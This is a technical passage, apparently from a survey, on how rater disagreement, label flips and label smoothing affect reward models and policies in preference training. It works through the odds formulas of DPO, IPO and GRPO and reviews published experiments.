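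Flips also increase the number of labels a model needs, even for the rigid model. Suppose 55% of a population prefers one option and 45% the other, and a model must learn which is more popular. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the recorded split is 54 to 46, so the lead shrinks from ten points to eight, while each label varies about as much as before. To identify the more popular option as reliably, the model needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.2 times at 16% and 3.7 times at 24%. Smoothing shrinks the lead by the same factor, but it also shrinks the random variation in the targets, so it needs no extra labels. In this simple case, smoothing therefore makes a model less extreme without the loss of accuracy that noise causes.

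*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of random label noise. When the noise rose from 20% to 40%, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.0% for one classifier and from 70.2% to 64.4% for the other. Calibration error more than doubled in both, from 0.064 to 0.160 and from 0.029 to 0.096.

The rise in calibration error does not prove that noise made these classifiers overconfident, because the measure also counts confidence that is too low. A model that had learned the flip rate perfectly, for example, would be underconfident on images it always classifies correctly. But the result does contradict the idea that more noise reliably brings confidence closer to accuracy. The paper's own method for improving calibration lowered the calibration error in all four settings but improved accuracy in only one, so it mostly failed to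 recover the accuracy lost to noise.

### Disagreement on hard items

So far we have assumed that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Human raters disagree mostly on difficult and ambiguous items, which could make their disagreement better than smoothing. Uniform smoothing reduces confidence about a clear photograph of a cat as much as about a blurred one, while split votes would mainly reduce confidence about the blurred one.

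Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, in a dataset called CIFAR10H. They then trained eight kinds of network on either the usual hard labels or the share of human votes each class received. Using vote shares instead of hard labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less familiar images. The networks also became far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. A network can't learn that difference from uniform smoothing, which adds no information about individual images.

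Another comparison suggests that the benefit depends on which images get the softer labels. Peterson and colleagues measured how well networks predicted the human votes on new images, using a loss for which lower is better. One network, VGG, had a loss of 0.54 after training on hard labels, 0.42 with soft labels that were the same for every image in a class, and 0.34 with each image's own votes. The class-wide labels already reflect that people confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks, so the remaining improvement came from information about individual images. Hard labels sampled from the human votes did about as well as the vote shares, at 0.35, so disagreement can help even when each training label names only one class.

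*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), which also uses CIFAR10H, tests more directly whether a model is uncertain about the right images. It ranks images separately by how widely the model spreads its probabilities and by how widely people spread their votes, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. A calibration score can't replace this test, because a model can have the right average confidence and still be unsure about the wrong images.

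Preference data is less favourable than CIFAR10H in two ways. The photographs have correct classes, so a split vote usually means that an image is hard to see, while raters who compare two answers may want different things. Preference datasets also have far fewer votes per item. An estimated share of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.06 with 51 votes and 0.22 with four, so many soft labels will be too extreme or too moderate by chance.

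### Hate speech and contested judgements

A task closer to preference data is deciding whether a social media post is hateful or merely offensive. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of them. They disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts and 35.5% of normal ones. In the test set, 42.6% of the contested posts were boundary cases, where annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive" and none chose "normal".

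Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first learned from majority votes. The second learned from vote shares, so a two-to-one split became 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output layer for each of 106 annotators and averaged the layers' predictions.

| Measure | Majority votes | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
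| Confidence when wrong on boundary cases | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on contested offensive posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

Keeping the disagreement made the models less confident in their mistakes but no better at avoiding them. Soft labels had almost no effect on accuracy. The separate outputs lowered confidence most, but they also misclassified three quarters of the contested offensive posts. Lower confidence in errors helps if someone acts on the uncertainty, for instance by sending doubtful posts to a human moderator, but not if the system simply acts on the most probable label.

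The accuracy figures probably make the models look worse than they are. The study counts a prediction as correct if it matches the majority of three annotators, but when the annotators split two to one, a different three might have voted the other way. No model can predict such majorities reliably, so the lack of improvement in accuracy is weak evidence against soft labels. The confidence figures cover only mistakes, so a model that was less confident about everything would look better even if it had learned nothing about which posts were contested.

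The annotators also highlighted the words behind their decisions, which gives some indication of why they disagreed. Among pairs who gave a boundary case different labels, 58.2% had highlighted mostly the same words, and the average overlap was about the same as for pairs who agreed. This fits annotators drawing the line between labels in different places better than it fits careless reading, although three annotators per post are too few to rule out mistakes.

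The study didn't train a model with ordinary label smoothing, which might also have lowered the majority-vote model's confidence in its errors from 0.710 to about 0.65. The result therefore can't show whether the annotators' actual votes mattered or whether any softer target would have had the same effect.

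## What does a split vote do to the reward model and the policy?

A three-to-one vote gives a reward model a modest score gap of about 1.1. The policy trained on those scores can still produce the majority answer almost every time, because the closed-form solution divides the gap by β, and β is usually small.

### From vote share to policy odds

Writing that solution once for answer A and once for answer B, and dividing one by the other, cancels the sum Z and leaves

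π(A|x)/π(B|x) = (π_ref(A|x)/π_ref(B|x)) · exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B))/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model the score difference is ln(p/(1 − p)). Dividing a logarithm by β is the same as raising the number inside it to the power 1/β, so

policy odds = reference odds · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reaches the same result for DPO and for reinforcement learning against a reward model. It gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the odds in the vote to a power between 10 and 100. The table assumes the reference policy was equally likely to give either answer.

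| Vote share p | Score gap | Policy odds at β = 1 | Policy odds at β = 0.1 | Probability of the majority answer at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 59,000 to 1 | 99.998% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 19 to 1 | 6 × 10¹² to 1 | Almost exactly 100% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit | 100% |

Any dissent keeps the best policy's odds finite, so disagreement prevents complete certainty. But the minority answer keeps a noticeable probability only when the vote is nearly even. For the policy to give answer B one time in ten, the vote has to be about 55 to 45.

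The KL penalty has so little effect here because it stays small even when the policy is certain. Moving from an even choice to always answering A adds β · ln 2 to the penalty, or about 0.07 at β = 0.1, while on the laptop question it raises the expected reward by half the score gap, about 0.55. The policy stops short of certainty only because the penalty rises faster as the policy gets closer to it. If q is the probability of A, the penalty rises with q at a rate of β · ln(q/(1 − q)), which equals the score gap of 1.1 only when the policy's log-odds reach 11.

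The reference policy can also outweigh the vote. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the trained policy's log-odds of A over B as the reference log-odds plus the score gap divided by β. It points out that this sum can be negative, meaning the trained policy favours B, even when most raters prefer A. Suppose the reference policy favours B by 100 to 1. At β = 0.1, a 60% vote for A leaves the trained policy still favouring B by 1.7 to 1, while a 75% vote makes it favour A by about 590 to 1. A close vote leaves more of the decision to the reference policy, which can make the result better or worse.

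The reference odds between two complete texts are rarely close to even. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled pairs of answers from two language models and found that one answer usually had nearly all of the pair's probability. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, since every additional token (a word or part of a word) multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. If each token had a probability of one half, 16 extra tokens would make an answer 65,536 times less likely, which is enough to cancel a 75% vote.

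The table therefore describes kinds of answer better than exact wordings. If all answers that recommend a new laptop have the same score, and all answers that leave the choice open share another, the formula also holds for the total probability of each kind. Reference odds of 1:1 are then plausible.

### Should the policy copy the vote?

Xiao and colleagues regard this sharpening as a fault. They call it "preference collapse" when training virtually disregards minority preferences, and they show that it happens even if the reward model has learned the vote shares perfectly. They think a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it, so it should give answer A in three of four replies to the laptop question. The formula produces this result only if β = 1 and the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer.

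The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. Training maximises the average of r − ln π, which makes the policy proportional to e^r and the odds between two responses exactly p/(1 − p). But most possible texts are nonsense, and the new objective rewards variety among those too. For one small model, perplexity (a measure of text quality where lower is better) rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty.

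Xiao and colleagues then applied the new term only to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference policy. This reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model. More than half of the mismatch remained for both models.

Slocum and colleagues take a similar approach, splitting the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one that rewards variety and one that penalises answers the reference policy finds improbable. With a weight of 1 on variety, the policy does not sharpen the vote's odds. In their experiments, raising that weight made answers more varied, but quality fell as the policy approached proportional output, and the best results came from intermediate weights.

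They suggest that label noise may be one reason. If random error caused the split, sharpening removes the error, as a majority vote would. A policy that copied the split in the laptop vote would repeat a misclick in a quarter of its answers.

Copying the raters' split can satisfy fewer users than always giving the majority answer, even when the dissent is genuine. If a quarter of users want B, a policy that always answers A gives 75% of them the answer they prefer. A policy that answers A three quarters of the time, without knowing who is asking, gives only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them the answer they prefer. Copying the split makes more sense where variety is itself useful, for instance when a model influences what a whole population reads, or when a user can ask for many attempts. On the hardest grade-school maths problems, Slocum and colleagues' method beat DPO by 10% with 128 attempts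 per problem, while DPO did best on the easy and medium ones.

Sharpening also seems to make models overconfident about facts. Slocum and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to the options in two multiple-choice tests. The DPO-trained model was much worse calibrated than its starting model, while adding weight on variety made calibration better than the starting model's at similar accuracy. These runs used the same labels, so the difference came from the change of objective. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) also attribute the overconfidence of preference-trained models to preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*.

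### When only a few people vote

So far p has been the vote share in the whole population, but a developer sees only a few votes. Small errors in a high vote share can change the policy a lot, because log-odds rise steeply near 1. At β = 0.1, raising the share from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the policy's odds by 58. So does raising it from 0.95 to 0.966, or from 0.99 to 0.993. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

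In their example, with a true vote share of 0.8 and β = 0.1, the formula gives odds of about a million to 1. The next table shows what an exact fit to three votes would give.

| Votes for A | Chance | Policy odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 51% | No limit, in favour of A |
| 2 of 3 | 38% | 1,024 to 1 in favour of A |
| 1 of 3 | 10% | 1,024 to 1 in favour of B |
| 0 of 3 | 1% | No limit, in favour of B |

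None of these outcomes is close to the right odds, and about one time in ten the policy becomes confident in the wrong answer. With a single vote, only the unlimited outcomes are possible, favoring A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think underfitting keeps reward models from such extremes. They do not measure it, but they cite earlier work in which regularising the reward model proved important. To address the problem, they change the loss so that unanimous votes no longer require an infinite score gap. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also holds that a separate reward model smooths out noisy labels. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that, with finite data, DPO's implied score gap tends to infinity whatever the value of β, even on pairs whose true vote is nearly tied.

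An unlimited gap can also make the preferred answer less probable, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities and can fall while both probabilities shrink. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO produced policies that gave even preferred answers almost no probability.

In practice, however, DPO stops short of its optimum. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) assumes that training on a comparison effectively ends once its push on the policy drops below a tolerance c. The tolerance represents everything that cuts training short, such as a shrinking learning rate. For a comparison labelled A, the push equals β times the probability the model still gives the opposite label. Training therefore ends when that probability falls to c/β, the same value the probability would reach if a fraction c/β of raters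 had dissented.

Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data with plain gradient descent and estimated c at about 0.0006. This is equivalent to an imaginary dissent of 6% at β = 0.01, but only 0.6% at β = 0.1. Stopping early keeps the policy's odds finite, but if the same tolerance held at β = 0.1, its log-odds could still move by about 51 on a unanimous comparison, compared with 11 for the real split on the laptop question.

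The same experiments show that β does not reliably predict how far a trained policy moves from the reference policy. Although in theory a smaller β allows larger moves, in one set of runs the KL divergence was largest at β = 0.002, at 0.83 per token, and smaller at values on either side. At very small β the policy hardly moved, because β also multiplies the size of each training step. More elaborate optimisers partly hide this effect. A DPO-trained policy can thus be less extreme than the formula predicts for reasons unrelated to the votes.

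When each comparison gets only one vote, disagreement restrains the reward model only if the model averages over similar comparisons. Suppose the data contain 400 prompts like the laptop question, each with one label, and the reward model gives all decisive answers one score and all open-ended answers another. About 300 labels favour the decisive answer, so the gap between the two scores settles near 1.1 and the formula applies.

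Chance still matters because dividing the gap by β also magnifies its sampling error. The gap's standard error is about 0.12, which becomes 1.2 when divided by a β of 0.1, so the policy's odds will typically fall between 19,000 and 190,000 to 1. With only 16 such prompts, the standard error is 0.58, and the odds can easily be off by a factor of 300 in either direction. Disagreement doesn't restrain a model that scores every prompt separately, just as wrong labels don't restrain an image classifier that has memorised them.

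*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) offers some evidence of this averaging. In its experiment, random labels were drawn once from the Bradley–Terry model and kept fixed, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that noisy labels require more comparisons before the noise averages out.

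### Random flips as a larger β

Some kinds of noise have exactly the same effect as a larger β. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates raters who are less sensitive to quality by dividing every score difference by a temperature before applying the logistic function. Doubling the temperature halves every difference, so a 90% vote becomes a 75% vote. In Kruzhilov's version of DPO, β equals the weight of the KL penalty divided by the scale of the raters' noise. If a developer keeps β fixed while the raters become noisier, the effect is therefore the same as a heavier penalty.

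Random flips behave differently. The next table uses a flip rate of 0.2 and β = 0.1, and assumes enough data for the flips to average out.

| True vote share | Recorded share | Log-odds before and after | Shrinkage factor | β with the same effect | Policy odds after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.41 and 0.24 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 11 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 and 0.62 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 490 to 1 |
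| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.94 and 1.21 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 180,000 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 and 1.35 | 3.4 | 0.34 | 720,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | No limit and 1.39 | No limit | None | 1,050,000 to 1 |

Flips shrink the gap most where raters agree most, and they put a ceiling on it. No single KL penalty β reproduces this pattern. Raising β to 0.24 matches the odds that flips produce for the 95% vote, but it cuts the odds for the 60% vote to about 5 to 1, half of what they are with flips. The ceiling still allows odds of a million to 1, so the policy can remain very confident. It also applies mainly to comparisons on which raters agree, where confidence is often justified.

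Unlike a change in β, flips can also produce preference data that no set of scores fits exactly. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that 94% prefer A to C, because score gaps add up. After flips at a rate of 0.2, the recorded shares are 68%, 68% and 76%. The first two imply a score gap of 1.51 between A and C, but the third implies 1.18. The reward model's fitted scores are therefore a compromise that depends on which pairs the dataset contains most often.

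*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a related problem for policies too simple to fit every vote. In its three-answer example, some mixes of comparisons lead DPO to favour the second-best answer, even though the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

### Which normalisation steps undo the shrinkage

Noise can act like a larger β only if the smaller scores reach the policy's training objective. Many training procedures rescale rewards before then, and some cancel a uniform shrinkage completely because they rescale the scores but not the KL penalty. Rescaling both together keeps the balance between them the same and changes only the size of the training steps.

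If split votes shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, subtracting a constant from every score doesn't restore them. Xiao and colleagues do this to bring the average reward to zero. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation can undo the shrinkage. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) samples answers from the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning begins and uses them to put every reward on a common, fixed scale. This is meant to combine different kinds of reward, but it would also cancel the effect of halving all of a reward model's scores.

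In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, whether standardising undoes the shrinkage depends on when it is done. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of an answer, while the KL penalty is spread over its tokens. Standardising the score before adding the penalty undoes the shrinkage, but it remains if the developer standardises the total or the advantages computed from that total, which measure how much better an answer did than expected.

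Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, writes out the standard normalisation:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

In the GRPO loss that *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, halving every score also halves the standard deviation, so dividing by it leaves the advantages unchanged. The KL penalty is a separate term, so the division does not affect it.

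The division also removes differences between prompts. Suppose all answers to the laptop question have one of two scores, and GRPO samples two answers at a time. If they differ, their advantages are +1 and −1, whatever the gap between the scores. Let q again be the probability of A. A mixed group occurs with probability 2q(1 − q), which gives an average push on the policy's log-odds of q(1 − q). The KL penalty pulls back with a force of β · q(1 − q) times the distance the log-odds have already moved. The two forces balance when that distance is 1/β:

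policy odds = reference odds · e^(1/β)

The size of the majority no longer affects the policy's odds. At β = 0.1 and even reference odds, the policy favours A by 22,000 to 1 whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer it. Without dividing by the standard deviation, a 51% vote would have led to odds of 1.5 to 1. The same reasoning gives odds of about 3 × 10¹¹ to 1 for groups of eight. Real answers also differ in quality in other ways, which add to the standard deviation, so a small reward gap can stay small relative to it. But if all the gaps shrink by the same factor, the standard deviation shrinks with them, and the division cancels the change.

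*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports this problem in a system that recommends items. Its reward was the share of people who had named an item. If only one of 40 people had named an item, dividing by the group's standard deviation could give it the same advantage as an item all 40 had named. In one run, the KL divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally once the researchers also controlled the length of its lists, so the paper treats the failure as a worst case. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids the problem. This still cancels any shrinkage that affects every prompt equally, but a prompt with a close vote keeps smaller advantages than one with a clear vote.

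Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO and RLOO, leave out the division and only subtract a group average (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO weights every gain in the success rate equally. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), GRPO without the division and with the ordinary KL penalty combines preferences much as standard preference training does. The odds formula then applies again.

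| Training step | Does a uniform shrinkage survive? | Do close votes still push less than clear ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the average reward | Yes | Yes |
| Dividing scores by a fixed standard deviation before adding the KL penalty | No | Yes |
| PPO, dividing score and penalty together | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation | No | Often not |
| GRPO, dividing by the batch's standard deviation | No | Yes |
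| Dr. GRPO and RLOO | Yes | Yes |
| DPO, which has no separate reward | Yes | Yes, if the data record the split |

Even when a reward is designed to make the policy match the split vote, subtracting the group average can prevent it from doing so. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to match the distribution of human opinion on survey questions. The model sampled two answers per question. Each answer earned more reward if many people had chosen it, and lost some if the two answers were the same. Both answers received the same penalty, so subtracting the average removed it and left only the reward for popularity. The model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error against human opinion rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected method, which credits each answer with its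 effect on the whole group, reduced the error to 0.08. These runs had no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation.

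## Does deliberate smoothing help in preference training?

If accidental disagreement protects a policy by softening its training targets, softening them on purpose should work at least as well, because a developer can choose the amount and no wrong labels are needed. Researchers have tried many versions of this since 2023, with mixed results. In one of the best-known early comparisons, the method that performed best removed the effect of disagreement from the loss, which is the opposite of smoothing.

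### Smoothing the loss or correcting it

In a 2023 note, Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO, which applies label smoothing to comparisons by treating every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) also assumes that labels are flipped at a rate ε, but uses that rate to cancel the average effect of the flips.

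| Method | Loss on one comparison | Push towards the recorded preference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −ln σ(s) | σ(−s) |
| Conservative DPO | −(1 − ε) ln σ(s) − ε ln σ(−s) | σ(−s) − ε |
| Robust DPO | [−(1 − ε) ln σ(s) + ε ln σ(−s)]/(1 − 2ε) | σ(−s) + ε/(1 − 2ε) |

DPO's push toward the labeled preference fades as σ(−s), the predicted probability of the opposite label, approaches zero. Under conservative DPO, the push reaches zero earlier, when that probability equals ε, and then reverses. Under robust DPO, it never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1. Robust DPO also strengthens the push in the wrong direction from reversed labels, but correct labels outnumber them. The robust loss averaged over the label flips equals the clean-label loss, as with backward correction in a classifier.

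That guarantee holds only on average. If a flexible model memorises a single label, the robust loss has no minimum and training keeps raising the model's confidence in that label, so the correction makes DPO's overconfidence on single labels worse.

The next table gives the score gap that best fits the laptop comparison, first using all four votes and then using only the majority's label.

| Loss | All four votes kept | Majority label only |
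|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.10 | No limit |
| Conservative, ε = 0.1 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Conservative, ε = 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| Robust, ε = 0.1 | 1.47 | No limit |
| Robust, ε = 0.25 | No limit | No limit |

If a quarter of the population really prefers B, the right gap is 1.10. DPO learns this gap from the four votes without smoothing, and adding smoothing makes it too small. Smoothing is appropriate when the split is real but missing from the data, as it is after a majority vote. In that case, ε should equal the missing minority share. If the dissenter misclicked and everyone prefers A, the right gap is unbounded, and correction with ε = 0.25 recovers it. The same correction erases the minority's preference if the split is real.

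The choice therefore depends on why the raters disagreed, which we can't tell from the votes alone. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the flip rate is known and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. Flipped labels also require more data even with correction. In their theory, robust DPO at a flip rate of 40% needs about 25 times as many comparisons as DPO on clean labels.

### IPO's bounded target

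Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues avoid infinite score gaps with a method named identity preference optimisation, or IPO. As Chowdhury and colleagues write it, the loss is (s − 1/2)², which pulls the gap back once it exceeds one half. With a vote share of p, the average loss is

p(s − 1/2)² + (1 − p)(s + 1/2)²

and it is smallest at s = p − 1/2. The score gap thus grows in proportion to the majority's lead instead of the log-odds. The effect on the policy is large. The table assumes β = 0.1, even reference odds and enough data to learn each vote share.

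| Vote share | DPO | Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 58 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 59,000 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 1 | No limit | 3.5 billion to 1 | 148 to 1 |

The usual amount of label smoothing still allows a policy to be almost certain. IPO restrains the policy far more, even when all the raters agree.

Random flips also have a simpler effect under IPO than under the Bradley–Terry losses. They multiply p − 1/2 by 1 − 2ε whatever the vote share, so they act exactly like a larger β. For example, a flip rate of 20% has the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.17.

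A bounded target does not solve every problem with preference data. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) transfers the judgements of a separate reward model to the policy. This performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data, but significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

### When correction beat smoothing

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses on IMDb film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, continued the first 20 tokens of each review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was high for positive reviews. The researchers kept only pairs of continuations whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, so the original labels contained no mistakes. They used 10,000 of these pairs for training and reversed each label with probability 0.4.

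The second column below gives the gap that best fits a 60:40 split under each loss. The entry for conservative DPO applies when the method uses the true flip rate. SLiC is a related method whose loss stops widening the gap once it reaches 1.

| Method | Best-fitting gap s | Mean true reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | No limit | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | No limit | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 1.00 | 0.90 |
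| DPO | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The rewards follow the size of the gap almost perfectly, which suggests that robust DPO scored highest largely because it let the policy move furthest. Moving far is harmless on this task because the classifier that defines the true reward never penalises a review for being too positive. A smaller β might have brought the other methods' rewards closer to robust DPO's.

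Distance does not explain everything, though. The researchers also trained reward models on the noisy labels and optimised policies against them with PPO. The mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with correction, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Smoothing helped here, even though it allows the smallest gap of the three.

The second test used HH-RLHF, whose flip rate is unknown. The researchers tried four values of ε with robust DPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and used the same value for conservative DPO. They then measured how much each method improved the model's win rate against the raters' preferred answers.

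| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

GPT-4 judged the larger model's answers, and Llama-2-13B judged the smaller model's. Smoothing again did worse than doing nothing, but the choice of ε favoured robust DPO, and conservative DPO might have done better with an ε chosen for it. The best ε was also well below the 24% flip rate implied by Anthropic's agreement rate. This would be expected if much of the disagreement is genuine, but large corrections may also fail because they amplify the randomness in the labels. Both experiments measured answer quality, so they do not show how smoothing affects calibration or over-optimisation.

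### Letting the model soften its own labels

Conservative DPO softens every label equally, while other methods use the model's own predictions to decide which labels to soften. The first of these methods was a response to OpenAI's finding with InstructGPT that a reward model's loss on new comparisons can rise after one pass over the data.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates this with three answers. The first has a true reward of 1, and the other two have a true reward of 0. The data compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer should win 73% of the time, and the 1,000 comparisons estimate this rate well. But the single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third answer. If it does, fitting the data fully gives the third answer an infinitely higher reward than the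 first, and the policy learns to give an answer whose true reward is 0.

Stopping training early limits the influence of rare comparisons. If all answers start with equal scores, then after one small training step each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. This difference is about +460 for the first answer, −460 for the second, and either +1 or −1 for the third, which was compared only once. The first answer therefore leads whichever way that one comparison went.

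Iterative data smoothing aims for the same protection over several passes. After each pass it moves every label towards the reward model's prediction:

new label = (1 − λ) · old label + λ · σ(s)

Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.7 in their language-model experiments. Suppose the only rater asked about the laptop was the dissenter, so the label gives B a target of 1, but the model predicts a 25% vote for B based on similar prompts. After one update the target for B is 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.25, or about 0.48, and after a second it is 0.32. The target approaches the 25% that the model learned from other comparisons. In their mathematical analysis, however, the scores and labels stop changing only when all scores are equal and all labels are one half. The process would eventually erase everything the model had learned, so it also has to be stopped before that happens.

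Zhu and colleagues tested iterative smoothing using a reward model with six billion parameters as the source of true preferences. They relabelled HH-RLHF comparisons by sampling from the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by this model's scores. Smaller reward models trained on the new labels in the ordinary way began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, while with iterative smoothing their test loss kept falling. The researchers then trained a small policy with PPO against each kind of reward model. The policy's true reward fell after a few thousand steps when the reward model had been trained in the ordinary way, but kept rising when it had been trained with smoothing.

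This is direct evidence that softer labels can reduce over-optimisation, which few of the other experiments measured. But the policies were compared at the same number of training steps rather than at the same distance from the reference policy. A flatter reward model may have only slowed the policy's movement away from the reference, and the decline might have come later.

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, ask how much smoothing each comparison should get. Without smoothing, a single label gives the right push on average, but the push varies greatly from one rater to the next. With ε at one half the variation disappears, and so does all information. If squared error is the measure, the best compromise is

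ε = 2p(1 − p)

which is zero for a unanimous comparison and one half for an even split. Since p is unknown, their method groups comparisons by how confident the model is, counts how often the labels in each group contradict the model's prediction, and uses that frequency as ε.

This counts disagreement twice, once in the labels and again in the smoothing. By their own analysis, a fully trained model predicts p² + (1 − p)² for the majority answer, which is the probability that two raters agree. For the laptop comparison, it would predict 0.625 when the true vote share is 0.75, so it would be underconfident by design.

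Huang and colleagues trained language models with 7 and 15 billion parameters and compared the new method with DPO using a fixed amount of smoothing. The new method's answers won more often, both when GPT-4 was the judge and when a separate reward model was. Win rates were the only outcome for these models, and one of the two training datasets was UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI, so the gain is weak evidence about disagreement among people.

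*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trains the final reward model on soft labels. Ten reward models score both answers in a comparison, and the soft label is σ(m), where m is the average gap between the score of the answer the rater preferred and the score of the other. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* used the same average to find doubtful labels. When the ten models score two answers about equally, the target is close to one half. In one comparison, the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a full answer about how to study for a test. The average gap was −5.86, which gives a target of 0.003 and in effect reverses the label.

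The method therefore smooths some labels and corrects others, and its results suggest that correction mattered more on harmful prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compared a policy trained on soft labels, and another trained after only reversing a fixed share of the most suspicious labels, with one trained in the ordinary way. On 100 harmful prompts, the soft-label policy won 69 times and lost 7, and the reversal policy did almost as well, with 66 wins and 10 losses. On ordinary requests for help, the soft-label policy won 24 times, lost 16 and tied 60. It also scored 6.32 on MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions, compared with 6.22 for the reversal policy and 5.82 for the ordinary one.

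Accuracy on the original validation labels was misleading. The ordinary reward model peaked higher on them than the denoised models did, but the advantage disappeared once GPT-4 had cleaned the labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model had been fitting noise.

### Margins from estimated disagreement

A developer can also raise the required gap where raters would agree, instead of lowering it where they would not. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, sample ten votes on each comparison from Llama-3 70B and use the loss −ln σ(s − m), where

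m = |votes for A − 5|/5

The margin m is 1 if all ten votes agree and 0 if they split evenly. A margin of zero leaves the ordinary loss unchanged, and a positive margin requires a larger gap. Although the paper calls this regularisation, the method trains harder on unanimous comparisons without softening the contested ones.

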